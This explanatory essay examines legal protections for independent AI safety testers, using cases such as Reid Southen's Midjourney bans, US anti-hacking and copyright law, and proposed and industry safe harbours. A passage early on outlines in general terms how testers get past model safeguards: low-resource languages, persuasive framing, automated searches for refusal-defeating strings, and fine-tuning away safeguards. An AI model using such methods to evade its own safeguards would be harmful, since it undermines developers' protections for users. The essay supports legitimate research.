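# Legal safe harbours for independent AI safety research: who and what they should protect

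## What outside testers of AI do and which laws they risk breaking

Independent AI safety researchers test AI systems for harmful, unsafe or unlawful behaviour and are neither employed nor directed by the systems' developers. Developers' terms of use often forbid these tests, and some tests may also break anti-hacking, copyright or criminal law. A safe harbour is a rule or promise that protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions. Researchers and security specialists have asked for one for AI testing since at least 2023. Most of the disagreement is about whom it should cover, because a loose definition would also protect people who merely call themselves researchers.

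In December 2023 Reid Southen, a concept artist who had worked on *The Hunger Games* and *The Matrix Resurrections*, tried a new version of Midjourney, a subscription service that generates images from short written prompts. He found that a few words about a film could produce images nearly identical to shots from it. He then worked with Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, to see how little prompting it took. They left out the names of films and characters and still got Darth Vader and the Mandalorian. The single word "screencap" was enough to produce what looked like frames from well-known films. They reported hundreds of recognisable characters from two weeks of work in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, published in January 2024. They also warned that ordinary customers might publish an infringing picture without knowing it.

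Marcus wrote at the time that Midjourney revoked Southen's access on the day he posted his first results. It then banned the next account he opened and two more that he needed to finish the project, and it kept the subscription fees. Just before Christmas, the company apparently also added a clause to its terms against using the service to "try to violate" intellectual property rights, threatening legal action or a permanent ban. Marcus and Southen inferred from the timing that Midjourney was trying to suppress their findings. Another user, Tim Boucher, told the Daily Dot that he had found a flaw by accident while making pictures of a "dystopian resort", and that Midjourney deleted his account less than 24 hours after an article about the flaw appeared.

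### Why testers provoke what the terms forbid

An evaluation is any structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Red teaming is an evaluation in which the tester acts as an adversary and tries to make the system misbehave. The term comes from computer security, where a red team has the organisation's permission to attack it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that people in AI now also use the term for tests by outsiders who may have no permission, and for tests that look for faults well beyond security, such as hate speech or instructions for self-harm.

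A developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, and the developer trains the model to refuse such requests or adds filters to block them. To find out whether these safeguards hold, an outside tester has to make the forbidden requests. A single plain request tells her little, because a determined misuser would keep trying. So she repeats it in a language for which the developer had little training data, adds an argument meant to persuade the model, or uses software to search for a string of characters that defeats the refusal. Outside researchers have found weaknesses with each of these methods, and have also shown that customers could remove a model's safeguards by training it further through the developer's own service. If the terms forbid attempting a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around safeguards, the tester breaches them even when the attempt fails.

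Testers of AI also depend on the developer more than investigators of older technologies did. Anyone can use a search engine without logging in, and many social media posts are public. Leading AI models are mostly available only to account holders, and outsiders can't see the responses other users get.

### Breach of contract and loss of the account

Opening an account means entering a contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are expressly a contract with the user and incorporate the company's usage policy, so breaching the policy breaches the contract. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. It bars users from intentionally bypassing the guardrails of Anthropic's products, including by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization from Anthropic", and makes no separate exception for research.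 The policy does allow some security research, but that allowance is part of the rules on breaking into computer systems and covers work on systems that the researcher owns, has permission to test, or can test under an authorised reporting programme.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which govern individual use of ChatGPT, prohibit bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations". They also prohibit extracting output automatically or by program, which covers the most common form of evaluation, where a script sends a model hundreds of questions and records the answers. A separate agreement covers business customers and those who connect their own software to the models, and its mid-2025 version contained the same ban on bypassing mitigations.

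Only the developer can enforce these terms, and its quickest remedy is to restrict or close the user's account. Anthropic may warn a user, slow the service down, or suspend or end access if it suspects a violation. A banned user who opens a new account violates the terms again, and Southen's third and fourth subscriptions would have broken that rule. OpenAI may suspend anyone whose use "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI", which, read literally, could include a user who makes an embarrassing discovery. Suspended users can appeal through its support team. Most other disputes go to private arbitration, though the company can ask a court for an order to stop abuse of its services. A user whom OpenAI has wrongly cut off can recover little, because the terms cap the company's liability at $100 or the past year's fees for the service, whichever is greater.

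Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. It is unknown how many belonged to testers, but a company working at this scale can probably rarely ask account holders what they were trying to find out. A ban can also disrupt more than one study, since researchers use the same accounts for the rest of their work. Longpre and colleagues add that opening a new account can be hard if the company also blocks the person's credit card and email address.

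### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. It covers at least every computer connected to the internet. Criminal penalties range from a fine to ten years in prison, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A company that suffers "damage" or "loss" can also sue.

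For most AI testers, the legal risk depends on what "authorization" means. They have accounts and log in with their own passwords, but if breaking the terms of service cancels their authorisation, every jailbreak is potentially a federal crime.

Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, asked a federal court whether breaking a website's terms of service for research was a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They wanted to test whether hiring websites such as LinkedIn and Monster ranked candidates differently by race or sex. They had funding and a research ethics board's approval, but their plan involved posting fictitious job-seekers and jobs, which the sites' terms prohibited. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the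 Act. The judge reasoned that such terms are long, changeable and seldom read, so they give poor notice of what could send a person to prison. Treating them as criminal law would also turn "each webmaster into his own legislature", and courts prefer the narrower reading of a criminal statute that remains ambiguous. The judge then dismissed the researchers' free-speech claim as moot because their plan was lawful under the Act. Researchers could still face civil liability under other laws, and one district court's decision does not bind other courts.

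The Supreme Court took up the statute a year later in the case of Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant who had used his own valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database for money. He had broken his department's rules, and a jury convicted him under the Act. The Court reversed. It held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files or databases, a test it called a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. Having a bad motive for looking at information otherwise open to him is not enough. The Court warned that the government's broader reading would make criminals of people who embellish an online dating profile.

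Together, the two rulings make it unlikely that an account holder commits a federal crime merely by typing a forbidden prompt. In a footnote, however, the justices left open whether only technical barriers can limit access for the purposes of the law, or whether contracts and policies can too. The digital-rights group EFF reads the rest of the opinion as a sign that clever drafting of terms will not easily create such a limit.

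A tester who returns after a ban has a weaker legal position. The judge in *Sandvig* cited an appeals court ruling that a person can violate the Act once the owner has explicitly revoked permission, but did not decide whether a cease-and-desist letter has that effect for a public website. Access to an AI service that requires a login is harder to defend than access to a public website, and a person in Southen's position, opening a fourth account after three bans, would have reason to worry about violating the Act.

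Some tests also look more like entry into a closed area than others. Getting a model to use rude language doesn't open any files, but getting it to disclose private data or hidden instructions arguably might. Neither court had to consider anything of the kind. Longpre and colleagues accept that the analysis is complicated for attacks on AI models. They also note that OpenAI described *The New York Times*'s testing of its model as hacking when it tried to have the newspaper's copyright suit dismissed. A developer that sued a tester under the Act would still have to show damage or loss. The justices in *Van Buren* tied both to technological harm such as corrupted files, so bad publicity would probably not count.

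### Copyright locks and forbidden content

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets a company sue anyone who bypasses a technical lock on a copyrighted work, and makes it a crime to do so wilfully for commercial gain. Security researchers sought and won an exemption, but the US Copyright Office turned down a comparable request for AI research in 2024.

Testers can also break separate criminal laws on content. In some jurisdictions, a person who knowingly prompts a model for certain material, especially sexual images of children, commits an offence whatever their purpose.

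### The forms protection can take

A tester who meets the conditions of an exemption to a law has not broken that law, and a court can often dismiss the claim early. But the exemption applies only to that law. Someone who satisfies the security exemption to section 1201 can still face a claim for breach of contract or a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

An affirmative defence leaves the conduct unlawful on its face and requires the defendant to prove the facts that excuse it, such as that she acted in good faith. Even if she wins, she may have paid for a lawyer through most of a lawsuit. That prospect can deter a graduate student or a university's cautious legal office almost as much as liability itself.

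Prosecutors can also announce that they will not prosecute certain conduct, as the Department of Justice did in 2022 for good-faith security research. Such a policy does not prevent private lawsuits, and the department can change it. Courts have been unwilling to rely on such statements. In *Van Buren*, the government pointed to a charging policy under which prosecution over terms of service "may not be warranted", and the U.S. Supreme Court observed that this did not prohibit prosecution. In *Sandvig*, the head of the department's computer crime section said he did not expect a prosecution over facts like the researchers', but testified that one was not impossible, and the judge found the threat credible. How far the 2022 policy extends to AI is also unsettled. CyberScoop reported that HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other businesses, has pressed the department for guidance.

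The last form is a contractual waiver, a company's promise not to enforce its own rights. Longpre and colleagues drafted one for AI developers. The developer would not sue under section 1201, would treat the research as "authorized" under the anti-hacking law, and would set aside conflicting terms of use for the research only. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. In return, the researcher would report flaws promptly, keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and stay away from other people's data. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard text that any company can use to authorise good-faith AI testing.

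A waiver binds only the company that signs it, so a film studio whose characters appear in the test images could still sue, and a prosecutor could still bring charges. The draft claims to protect testers only from civil liability. Its "authorized" clause might also give them some protection from prosecution, because access with the owner's permission is hard to prosecute as unauthorized access, but it could not help with charges over illegal content.

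### Protection from suit, protection of the account, and access

All four forms are legal safe harbours, meaning rules or promises about legal consequences, and they leave the developer free to close a researcher's account. Longpre and colleagues therefore also propose a technical safe harbour, in which a company commits not to suspend or otherwise penalise accounts for good-faith research and provides an independent appeal when it does so by mistake. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, several of them say this commitment should also cover rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send. A technical safe harbour is harder to design than a legal one because the developer may be unable to tell a careful tester from a criminal while the test is going on. Longpre and colleagues suggest having a university or another outside body vouch for researchers in advance, or reviewing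 suspensions afterwards.

A right of access goes further, since it obliges the developer to let a researcher in, perhaps to parts of the system that ordinary customers never reach. Southen's case shows how the three protections differ. Midjourney threatened legal action in its new terms but did not need it to shut him out, so a legal safe harbour alone would have left him banned. A technical safe harbour would have restored his accounts. Neither would have let him and Marcus find out how much of its training material Midjourney had used without a licence, because they would have needed the company's records for that.

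### Evidence that the risks deter research

It is harder to establish whether these risks stop people from doing the work than to establish the risks themselves. The main source is again Longpre and colleagues, 23 researchers who in early 2024 compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. The terms of at least six prohibited much of the research that outsiders had already published. The legal protection that companies offered mostly covered traditional security flaws such as account break-ins, and Meta and Anthropic kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI widened its protection to include academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper. Cohere allowed stress tests of its service but made no explicit legal promise. The team found signs of an appeals process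 at only three of the seven companies.

The evidence about testers' behaviour is thinner than the evidence about policies, and comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, most often Midjourney, but withheld most details to protect the people concerned. Colleagues described waiting until somebody else had tried a method without consequences. Some chose milder attacks, or tested text when images would have been more revealing, and some showed their results only to close contacts. Others had the impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped an application to its access programme.

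The paper calls its sample imperfect and skewed because it includes only people who chose to do safety research, and so leaves out anyone deterred by the legal risk. This would lead it to understate the problem. It could also overstate the problem, because the group behind it was campaigning for a safe harbour and collected the experiences of its own circle. The paper does not count abandoned projects. Its bibliography lists dozens of published attacks on commercial models, and it describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. The record in *Sandvig* is similarly mixed. The plaintiffs had already done research of the kind they said the law chilled, yet Mislove testified that he worried about exposing his students to prosecution. The evidence supports the claim that legal uncertainty shapes which tests people run and how they publish them, but it does not show how much research is missing.

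A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) restated the finding that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. The brief shares six authors with the original paper and draws on the same review, so it doesn't independently confirm the finding.

Since then developers have added ways to get permission. In March, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts reports of serious abuse and safety risks even if they are not security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It excludes general jailbreaks that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program*. OpenAI also runs a separate programme for biological risks, where testers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic lets users in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. Testers with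 a planned project in one of these fields can therefore apply through routes that did not exist in early 2024. Southen, however, had no planned project. He noticed something odd in a product he was paying for and kept going. An OpenAI or Anthropic customer who did that today by working round a safeguard would still breach their contract.

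## Protecting anyone who tests in good faith, judged afterwards

Reid Southen was a concept artist when he began testing Midjourney, and a safe harbour reserved for recognised AI researchers would probably have excluded him. The broadest proposals would cover him because they protect anyone who tests in good faith and require no degree, employer or advance approval. If a dispute arises, a court decides afterwards whether the tester kept to the conditions.

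Longpre, Southen and colleagues proposed this for AI in 2024, drawing on a plan that lawyers had written two years earlier for people who study social media.

### Why the protection attaches to the project

In autumn 2020, Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, and Laura Edelson, a doctoral student there. They ran Ad Observer, a browser add-on that let volunteers share the ads Facebook showed them. They had used its data to find substantial flaws in how Facebook enforced its political ad policy. Facebook said the add-on broke its ban on automated data collection. When they refused to disable it, the company suspended their accounts, which also cut them off from the data it officially offers to researchers.

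The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented McCoy and Edelson, published a draft bill by Alex Abdo and four colleagues in January 2022. The bill would protect "any person" from civil and criminal liability for collecting information from a social media platform for research or journalism, provided the project's purpose was to inform the general public about matters of public concern and the information was used for nothing else. The person would also have to take reasonable measures to protect users' privacy and to avoid misleading users with any test accounts. They could not give the information to a government body or materially burden the platform's operation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would set the details by regulation.

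Abdo and his colleagues attached the protection to projects because people without formal credentials do much of the useful work. They also thought "researcher", and especially "journalist", was hard to define. Letting platforms or the government define these words would undermine the protection, since both might want to exclude their critics. A narrow definition might also violate the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech.

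The point about credentials is probably even stronger for AI. Southen and Tim Boucher came across flaws as paying customers. People use the leading models in many languages and for purposes that no developer has fully anticipated, and Longpre and colleagues doubt that company safety teams are large or varied enough to represent all these users. An approved list of outside experts would have some of the same gaps.

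Anyone could claim the protection, but only by meeting its conditions. A person who uses a model to write malware and then calls it research would still have to show a court that he avoided harm and reported what he found, so he would be about as exposed to a lawsuit as before. Under the institute's bill, platforms could also keep their technical barriers and add new ones, though researchers who got past them while meeting the conditions would be protected from lawsuits.

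*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) goes further, stating that safety testing adds no safety risks because foreign adversaries would find the same flaws anyway. That may be true of a well-funded intelligence service, but it is less convincing for a teenager who copies a published jailbreak he could never have devised. The paper's own proposal also includes a waiting period, which makes sense only if publication can do harm.

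In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to exempt public-interest research from its terms. After several months Facebook refused, saying that it could not tell good-faith from bad-faith uses of the same tools. The institute replied that the law draws such distinctions elsewhere, for instance when it lets medical researchers use sensitive health records, sometimes without the patients' consent. The comparison is limited because US rules generally require a review board to approve that kind of use in advance, whereas the institute would have a court review the project afterwards.

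### The Justice Department's definition, clause by clause

A conduct test needs a definition of good faith, and most American versions derive from one that the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, recommended in October 2021. The Department of Justice adopted that definition in May 2022. In the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* chapter of its manual, the department tells federal prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant carried out, and intended, "good-faith security research".

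The first requirement is that the person accessed a computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a flaw. This excludes someone who finds a hole in a shop's website and copies the customers' card numbers. The department's example of someone excluded is a person who looks for security holes to extort the owner. Mixed motives are a harder case, because testers also want publications, bounties, newspaper stories or better jobs, and a strict reading of "solely" would disqualify nearly all of them. It is more sensible to apply the word to what testers do inside the system, not to what they hope to gain from doing it well.

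The flaw must also be "a security flaw or vulnerability", which excludes much of AI safety research. A security flaw typically lets someone do what the system's owner meant to prevent, such as reading another customer's files. A hiring model that ranks Black applicants lower than equally qualified white ones need not have such a flaw, since it may be running exactly as its developer built it. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove's study of hiring websites, the subject of the *Sandvig* case, would fall outside the definition for this reason, as would tests for dangerous medical advice and Southen's film stills. Jailbreaks are a borderline case. The tester defeats a safeguard, as a hacker would, but she usually gets a piece of text and has not entered anybody's files.

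The tester must also work in a manner "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". The clause concerns how she planned the work, so she does not automatically lose protection if there is an accident. It excludes, for example, an experiment that could knock a live hospital system offline. The clause is awkward for AI because the harm often depends on what happens to the output. Extracting instructions for a poison hurts nobody if the tester stores them safely, but posting them online might. "Any harm" is also a strict standard for bias research, since fictitious job advertisements waste some real applicants' time.

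The department's list of harms to avoid does not include harm to the company, so a finding that merely embarrasses a developer does not count against the tester. IBM (2025) adopted almost the same definition for its own safe harbour but added IBM to those the researcher must avoid harming. Read literally, this could make an accurate but damaging report about an IBM product evidence of bad faith.

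Finally, the researcher must use what she learns "primarily to promote the security or safety" of that class of devices or online services, or of the people who use them. Selling a flaw to criminals fails this test, but publishing it or earning a fee for reporting it can pass, because "primarily" allows for other benefits. The word "safety" does not extend protection to AI research beyond security flaws, because it describes only how the researcher uses her findings, and the earlier clause has already limited those to security flaws. The clause also mentions only users, while many AI problems harm other people. Job applicants whom a model rejects are usually not its users, and neither are the women whose faces appear in fake nude pictures.

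For most AI testers, other parts of the Department of Justice policy matter more than its good-faith definition. The department will not prosecute someone solely for breaking the terms of a web service that is open to the public through free or paid registration, such as ChatGPT or Midjourney, whatever the user's motives. This protection ends once the owner expressly revokes permission, for example in a clear cease-and-desist letter that the user receives and understands. A security researcher who continues after that may still qualify under the good-faith definition, but a bias researcher does not. Neither can enforce the policy in court, because it states that it creates no legal rights.

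### Earlier tests in copyright law

Congress tried to define good-faith research as early as 1998, when it passed section 1201 with two permanent exceptions to the ban on breaking copyright locks. Both are still in the U.S. Code. Subsection (g) covers encryption research, and subsection (j) covers security testing. The Librarian of Congress, who can grant exemptions for three years at a time, has added a third exception for security research. Its current text is in the Federal Register (2024).

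| Rule | What counts about the person | What counts about the conduct | Owner's permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1201(g), encryption research | Study, employment, training or experience in the field | Lawful copy; need to break the lock; how she spread the results; whether and when she notified the copyright owner | She must have tried in good faith to get it |
| Section 1201(j), security testing | Nothing | Whether she used the results solely for the owner's security or shared them directly with the developer; whether she kept them from aiding infringement | Required |
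| Renewable exemption, security research | Nothing | Setting designed to avoid harm; results used primarily for security or safety; no help to infringers | Required, unless she works on a device she lawfully acquired |
| Department of Justice policy | Nothing | Sole purpose of testing; manner designed to avoid harm; results used primarily for security or safety | Not required |

A court considers the researcher's background only under the encryption exception, and even there it is one factor to weigh. A self-taught cryptographer could point to her experience. According to Digital Law Online, the House and Senate negotiators added the security-testing exception because they feared that the encryption exception might be too narrow for some legitimate testing. They dropped the background factor but made the owner's permission compulsory, so the exception doesn't help anyone whose work the owner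 wants to stop.

Another weakness of the two permanent exceptions is that each applies only if the researcher breaks no other law, and the statute names the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in particular. A researcher found liable under that Act therefore loses her copyright defence as well.

The renewable exemption once had the same defect. The Samuelson-Glushko Technology Law & Policy Clinic's *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption* reproduces an earlier wording, under which research qualified only if it "does not violate any applicable law". The computer scientists Felten and Halderman petitioned the Copyright Office to remove that condition. They also objected to a fixed list of eligible devices and to a rule that the work take place in a "controlled environment", arguing that such ambiguities deterred good-faith research. All three limits have since been removed, and the current text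 includes only a warning that the exemption is no defence under other laws. Officials were evidently willing to loosen a conduct test after it had been in force for some years, though the researchers had to keep petitioning.

They also have to keep petitioning for the exemption. The current one dates from October 2024 and lasts three years. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists good-faith security research among the renewals requested by the 24 August 2026 deadline.

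This exemption helps someone who downloads an AI model and looks for security flaws on her own machine. It does much less for someone testing ChatGPT or Claude, because they run on computers that the developer controls and she needs authorisation from the owner or operator. In 2024 the Copyright Office refused to recommend a separate exemption for AI research, so this limit remained.

### The 2024 proposal for AI

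Longpre and colleagues broaden the Justice Department's definition of good-faith research to include provoking any unwanted behaviour that the developer's usage policy normally forbids. If a policy bans generating hate speech, for example, researchers could test whether the model will produce it. The proposal also covers "any system flaws", so testing a hiring model for bias would count even if no policy mentions it.

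The developer would promise not to take or threaten legal action. Threats matter because a lawyer's letter may well be enough to make a graduate student stop testing. All of the legal promises, including the waiver of the developer's own claims, depend on the researcher following the developer's vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how they may test its systems and report flaws. The proposal's most important condition is that the developer must not be the sole judge of whether the researcher acted in good faith.

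The developer would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers' accounts for good-faith research. It could not restrict a project on the grounds that the results might hurt the company. It would run an access programme with independent, transparent and timely review of applications. Anyone whose account it restricted could appeal, and it would reinstate researchers it had penalised wrongly.

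In return, the researcher would have to test only the systems that the policy covers, without disrupting them, destroying data or degrading the service for other users. She could not deliberately open, change or use other people's data. If a flaw exposed some to her, she would have to stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy. These duties come almost unchanged from computer security, and most carry over well to AI testing. For example, a tester who asks a chatbot for extremist propaganda can easily avoid crashing the server.

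The disclosure duty carries over to AI less well. Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw to the party that can fix it and waiting an agreed time before publishing. Under the draft, the wait is usually 90 days but can be longer if publication would break the law. For ordinary software, this gives the company time to issue a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. The same is true of some AI flaws, such as a string of characters that switches off a model's refusals. But a finding that a model marks down essays by non-native speakers gives attackers nothing to use. Waiting three months to publish it would mainly spare the developer bad press while more students got unfair marks.

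Southen's case fits the duty badly because he posted his first results while he was still testing. If his findings count as a vulnerability, the draft would have required him to tell Midjourney first and wait. But the authors write of keeping "vulnerability details" confidential, so perhaps he could have announced the problem and withheld the prompts. A version written for AI would work better if it tied the wait to the danger of misuse. The authors also quote the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, which wants the norms of security disclosure to apply "eventually" to AI misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer or user intended.

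The promise about accounts is also less open than the promise about lawsuits, because the developer cannot wait for a court's verdict. Longpre and colleagues propose that universities and non-profits give special access keys to researchers they trust and take responsibility for any misuse. An artist without an institution would have to rely on the appeal after the company had suspended his account.

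Developers have been slow to offer safe harbours voluntarily. In a June 2024 memo, Klyman and colleagues reported that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to. They ask Congress to extend the safe harbour in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill on access to social media data, to cover generative AI research. An early draft of the bill included the Knight institute's safe harbour almost word for word. In the version on file at the U.S. Congress, section 9 protects research on social media platforms.

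Adding the words "AI models" to the bill would not be enough, however. The Knight First Amendment Institute's text defines a platform as a service through which two or more users interact publicly, and it protects the collection of existing information, such as posts and advertisements. A researcher who jailbreaks a model elicits a new response in a private session, so Congress would need new wording to cover that. The memo contains draft language for a bug bounty programme at the Department of Defense but none for the safe harbour.

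The security industry has also had to write separate text. HackerOne offers its customers two safe harbour statements. The older one repeats the Justice Department's definition and covers conventional systems. The newer one covers tests of model behaviour, unintended outputs, safety bypasses and robustness. A company can adopt either one alone, so a researcher who sees that a company has a safe harbour still needs to check which.

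### Laws in Belgium and Portugal, and the British debate

Some European countries protect good-faith testers by law. Since February 2023, Belgium has let people look for vulnerabilities in a computer system without its owner's permission. They must act without intent to harm, go no further than necessary, and report what they find to the owner and to the national authority, the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium. They may not publish without the centre's consent. This rule is stricter than the 90-day wait that Longpre and colleagues propose, because the wait for consent has no fixed end.

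Portugal followed with a decree published on 4 December 2025. It added an article to the cybercrime law on "acts not punishable due to public interest in cybersecurity" (translation from Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*). ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025) reports that the article covers conduct that used to be criminal, including unauthorised access and the interception of data. Researchers must act only to find vulnerabilities, use proportionate methods and respect the rules on personal data. They must also report immediately to the national cybersecurity centre, according to Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution*. The law firm ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026) notes that the decree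 came into force on 3 April 2026.

Accounts differ on how the Portuguese rule restricts financial gain, which matters to people who test for a living. Infosecurity Magazine describes a ban on acting for "economic advantage", which might exclude anyone hoping for a bounty. HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* describes a ban on "improper financial gain", which would not exclude them. HackerOne earns its money from bounty programmes, so it has reason to prefer the second reading, but that reading is also more practical.

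In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime and has no defence for research. When Portugal changed its law, the British government was still considering an exemption or some form of safe harbour, according to HEAL Security's *Portugal updates cybercrime law to exempt security researchers*.

The Belgian and Portuguese protections were not written specifically for AI flaws. An attack that makes an AI assistant leak a stranger's emails would probably count as a vulnerability in both countries. Racial bias, dangerous advice and copied film stills probably would not, for the same reason they fall outside the American definition. The gap is smaller in practice because most AI testers have more to fear from the contract and losing their accounts than from anti-hacking law.

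### The researcher's uncertainty beforehand

If a court judges good faith only afterwards, an honest researcher has to decide whether to run an experiment without knowing how a judge may later view it. This kind of legal uncertainty already troubles security researchers. New America, a US think tank, says in *Cybersecurity Research Shouldn't Be a Crime* that its Open Technology Institute experienced it first-hand while checking the privacy and security of consumer products.

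The Knight First Amendment Institute accepts part of the objection. In the paper accompanying its bill, it explains that a researcher who is sued would have to show the court that she met the bill's conditions. Her burden would be much the same as with an affirmative defence, although the bill's wording, that "no civil claim will lie" against a qualifying project, sounds like immunity. The Institute also expects platforms to challenge projects informally before they sue, and some researchers to explain themselves to the company in the hope of avoiding a lawsuit. Explaining a project to the company is easier for a well-resourced newspaper than for a student.

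Later events can also undo the protection. Under the bill, the researcher may use the information only to inform the public, so a journalist who gathers data for a story and later sells it to a marketing firm loses her defence. That penalty is reasonable for deceit, but harsher on a team that shares its data in good faith with someone who then misuses it. For company promises, HackerOne makes the protection harder to remove. Once the safe harbour has covered a piece of research, a later disagreement cannot remove it unless clear evidence shows that the researcher acted in bad faith all along.

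Detailed rules published in advance would reduce the uncertainty. The institute's bill gives the FTC 180 days to define permitted methods, required privacy measures and what counts as a material burden on a platform. A researcher could then check her plan against a regulation instead of guessing how a judge will interpret "reasonable". HackerOne also advises researchers to ask the company about borderline conduct before they begin. That works if the company answers and doesn't want to prevent the study, but McCoy and Edelson already knew that Facebook opposed theirs.

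Even an uncertain defence leaves a tester better off than having no safe harbour, because without one, a tester who jailbreaks a model against the developer's terms can be fairly sure that she is breaching a contract. Advance approval would give her more certainty, but only if she could get it, and people who find a flaw by accident have usually started testing before they could apply.

How much doubt remains depends on how the conditions are worded. A tester can mostly settle before she starts whether she will touch other people's data, overload a server or report to the developer, but she cannot know whether a court will decide that she used her results "primarily" for safety or that her plan avoided "any" harm. A statute that relied mainly on conditions she can settle in advance, and considered motive only in clear cases such as extortion, would remain open to everyone and still give an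 honest tester a fair idea of whether she was protected.

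## Leaving permission to the developer

Supporters of voluntary authorisation would leave it to developers to give permission, because a tester who has the owner's permission does not have to guess how a judge will later interpret "good faith". A developer can publish a standing permission that anyone may use or admit chosen researchers to a programme, and it can do either without waiting for Congress or a court.

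### The case for asking the owner

Developers understand the risks of testing better than outsiders do because they know which tests could slow the service for paying customers, where other people's data is stored, and which safeguards block the most dangerous information. They can also offer access that no statute is likely to require. Anthropic, for example, has invited researchers to attack an updated version of its safety classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, before releasing it. A flaw found at that stage puts nobody at risk, because no customer depends on the updated version yet.

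Permission also removes most anti-hacking liability. The American and British laws both punish unauthorised access, so a researcher who has the owner's consent usually doesn't break them. This matters most in Britain, which has no research defence. The owner's consent would also meet a condition of the American copyright exemption for security research.

Companies can also move faster than lawmakers, since a company can rewrite its terms in a week, while the copyright exemption comes up for renewal every three years. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, argued in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that companies are deploying AI faster than legal frameworks can keep up. But a company can narrow its terms as quickly as it widens them, as Midjourney apparently did while Reid Southen was still testing. Anthropic's bug-bounty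 rules, which set out how outsiders may look for flaws and be paid for them, partly address this problem. Anthropic can change the rules at any time, but the old ones still govern flaws that researchers reported before the change.

### What a published promise does in law

IBM's safe harbour policy, for example, says the company will consider qualifying research authorised, which gives researchers a defence against a claim under anti-hacking law. The policy waives any of IBM's terms that conflict with the research, which gives them a defence against a claim for breach of contract. IBM also promises not to pursue or recommend legal action, which covers any other claims it might have. If IBM sued anyway, the researcher could show the court the policy as evidence that the company had consented.

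She could lose all of this by breaking a condition. IBM requires her to stop once she confirms that a flaw exists or comes across sensitive data, and she may not use the flaw to move into other systems. She must also give IBM a reasonable time to fix the problem before she publishes, and IBM defines what is reasonable. It recommends waiting until at least 30 days after the fix is public, so a slow fix could mean a long wait.

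IBM's waiver, like any other, does not bind prosecutors, copyright owners or other businesses whose computers a test reaches. GitHub, which hosts software projects, acknowledges this limit in its own safe harbour and limits what it tells third parties. It promises not to report good-faith researchers to the police. If a flaw affects another company, GitHub will not share even anonymous details with that company until the company commits not to take legal action against the researcher.

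### HackerOne's standard text

On 20 January 2026 HackerOne released its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, the newer of its two standard texts and the one that covers tests of a model's behaviour. A company that adopts it agrees to treat such research as authorised, take no legal action, grant a limited exemption from restrictive terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party pursues a claim. It is unclear from the announcement whether that support includes paying for a lawyer. The promise applies only to AI systems the company owns or controls.

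A company adopts HackerOne's AI safe harbour by selecting one option in a settings menu. HackerOne's older Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which covers conventional security research, is on by default in new programmes, but the AI version is not. Once a company has selected it, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off, and a badge on the programme's page shows researchers that it applies.

Adopting the AI safe harbour does not change which systems a company has opened to testing. A bank might adopt it and list its website and payment app, but leave its customer-service chatbot off the list. Someone who wanted to jailbreak the chatbot could not safely rely on the safe harbour badge alone and would also have to check the list.

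HackerOne's guide is more generous about timing. It would protect good-faith research by default, whether or not the researcher accepted certain terms when she sent in her report. Work she did before she knew about the programme can therefore qualify, which would suit people who stumble on a flaw, as Southen did. Under the guide, the company should not decide alone that she acted in bad faith. The two sides should try to agree and, if they fail, look to best practices and standards.

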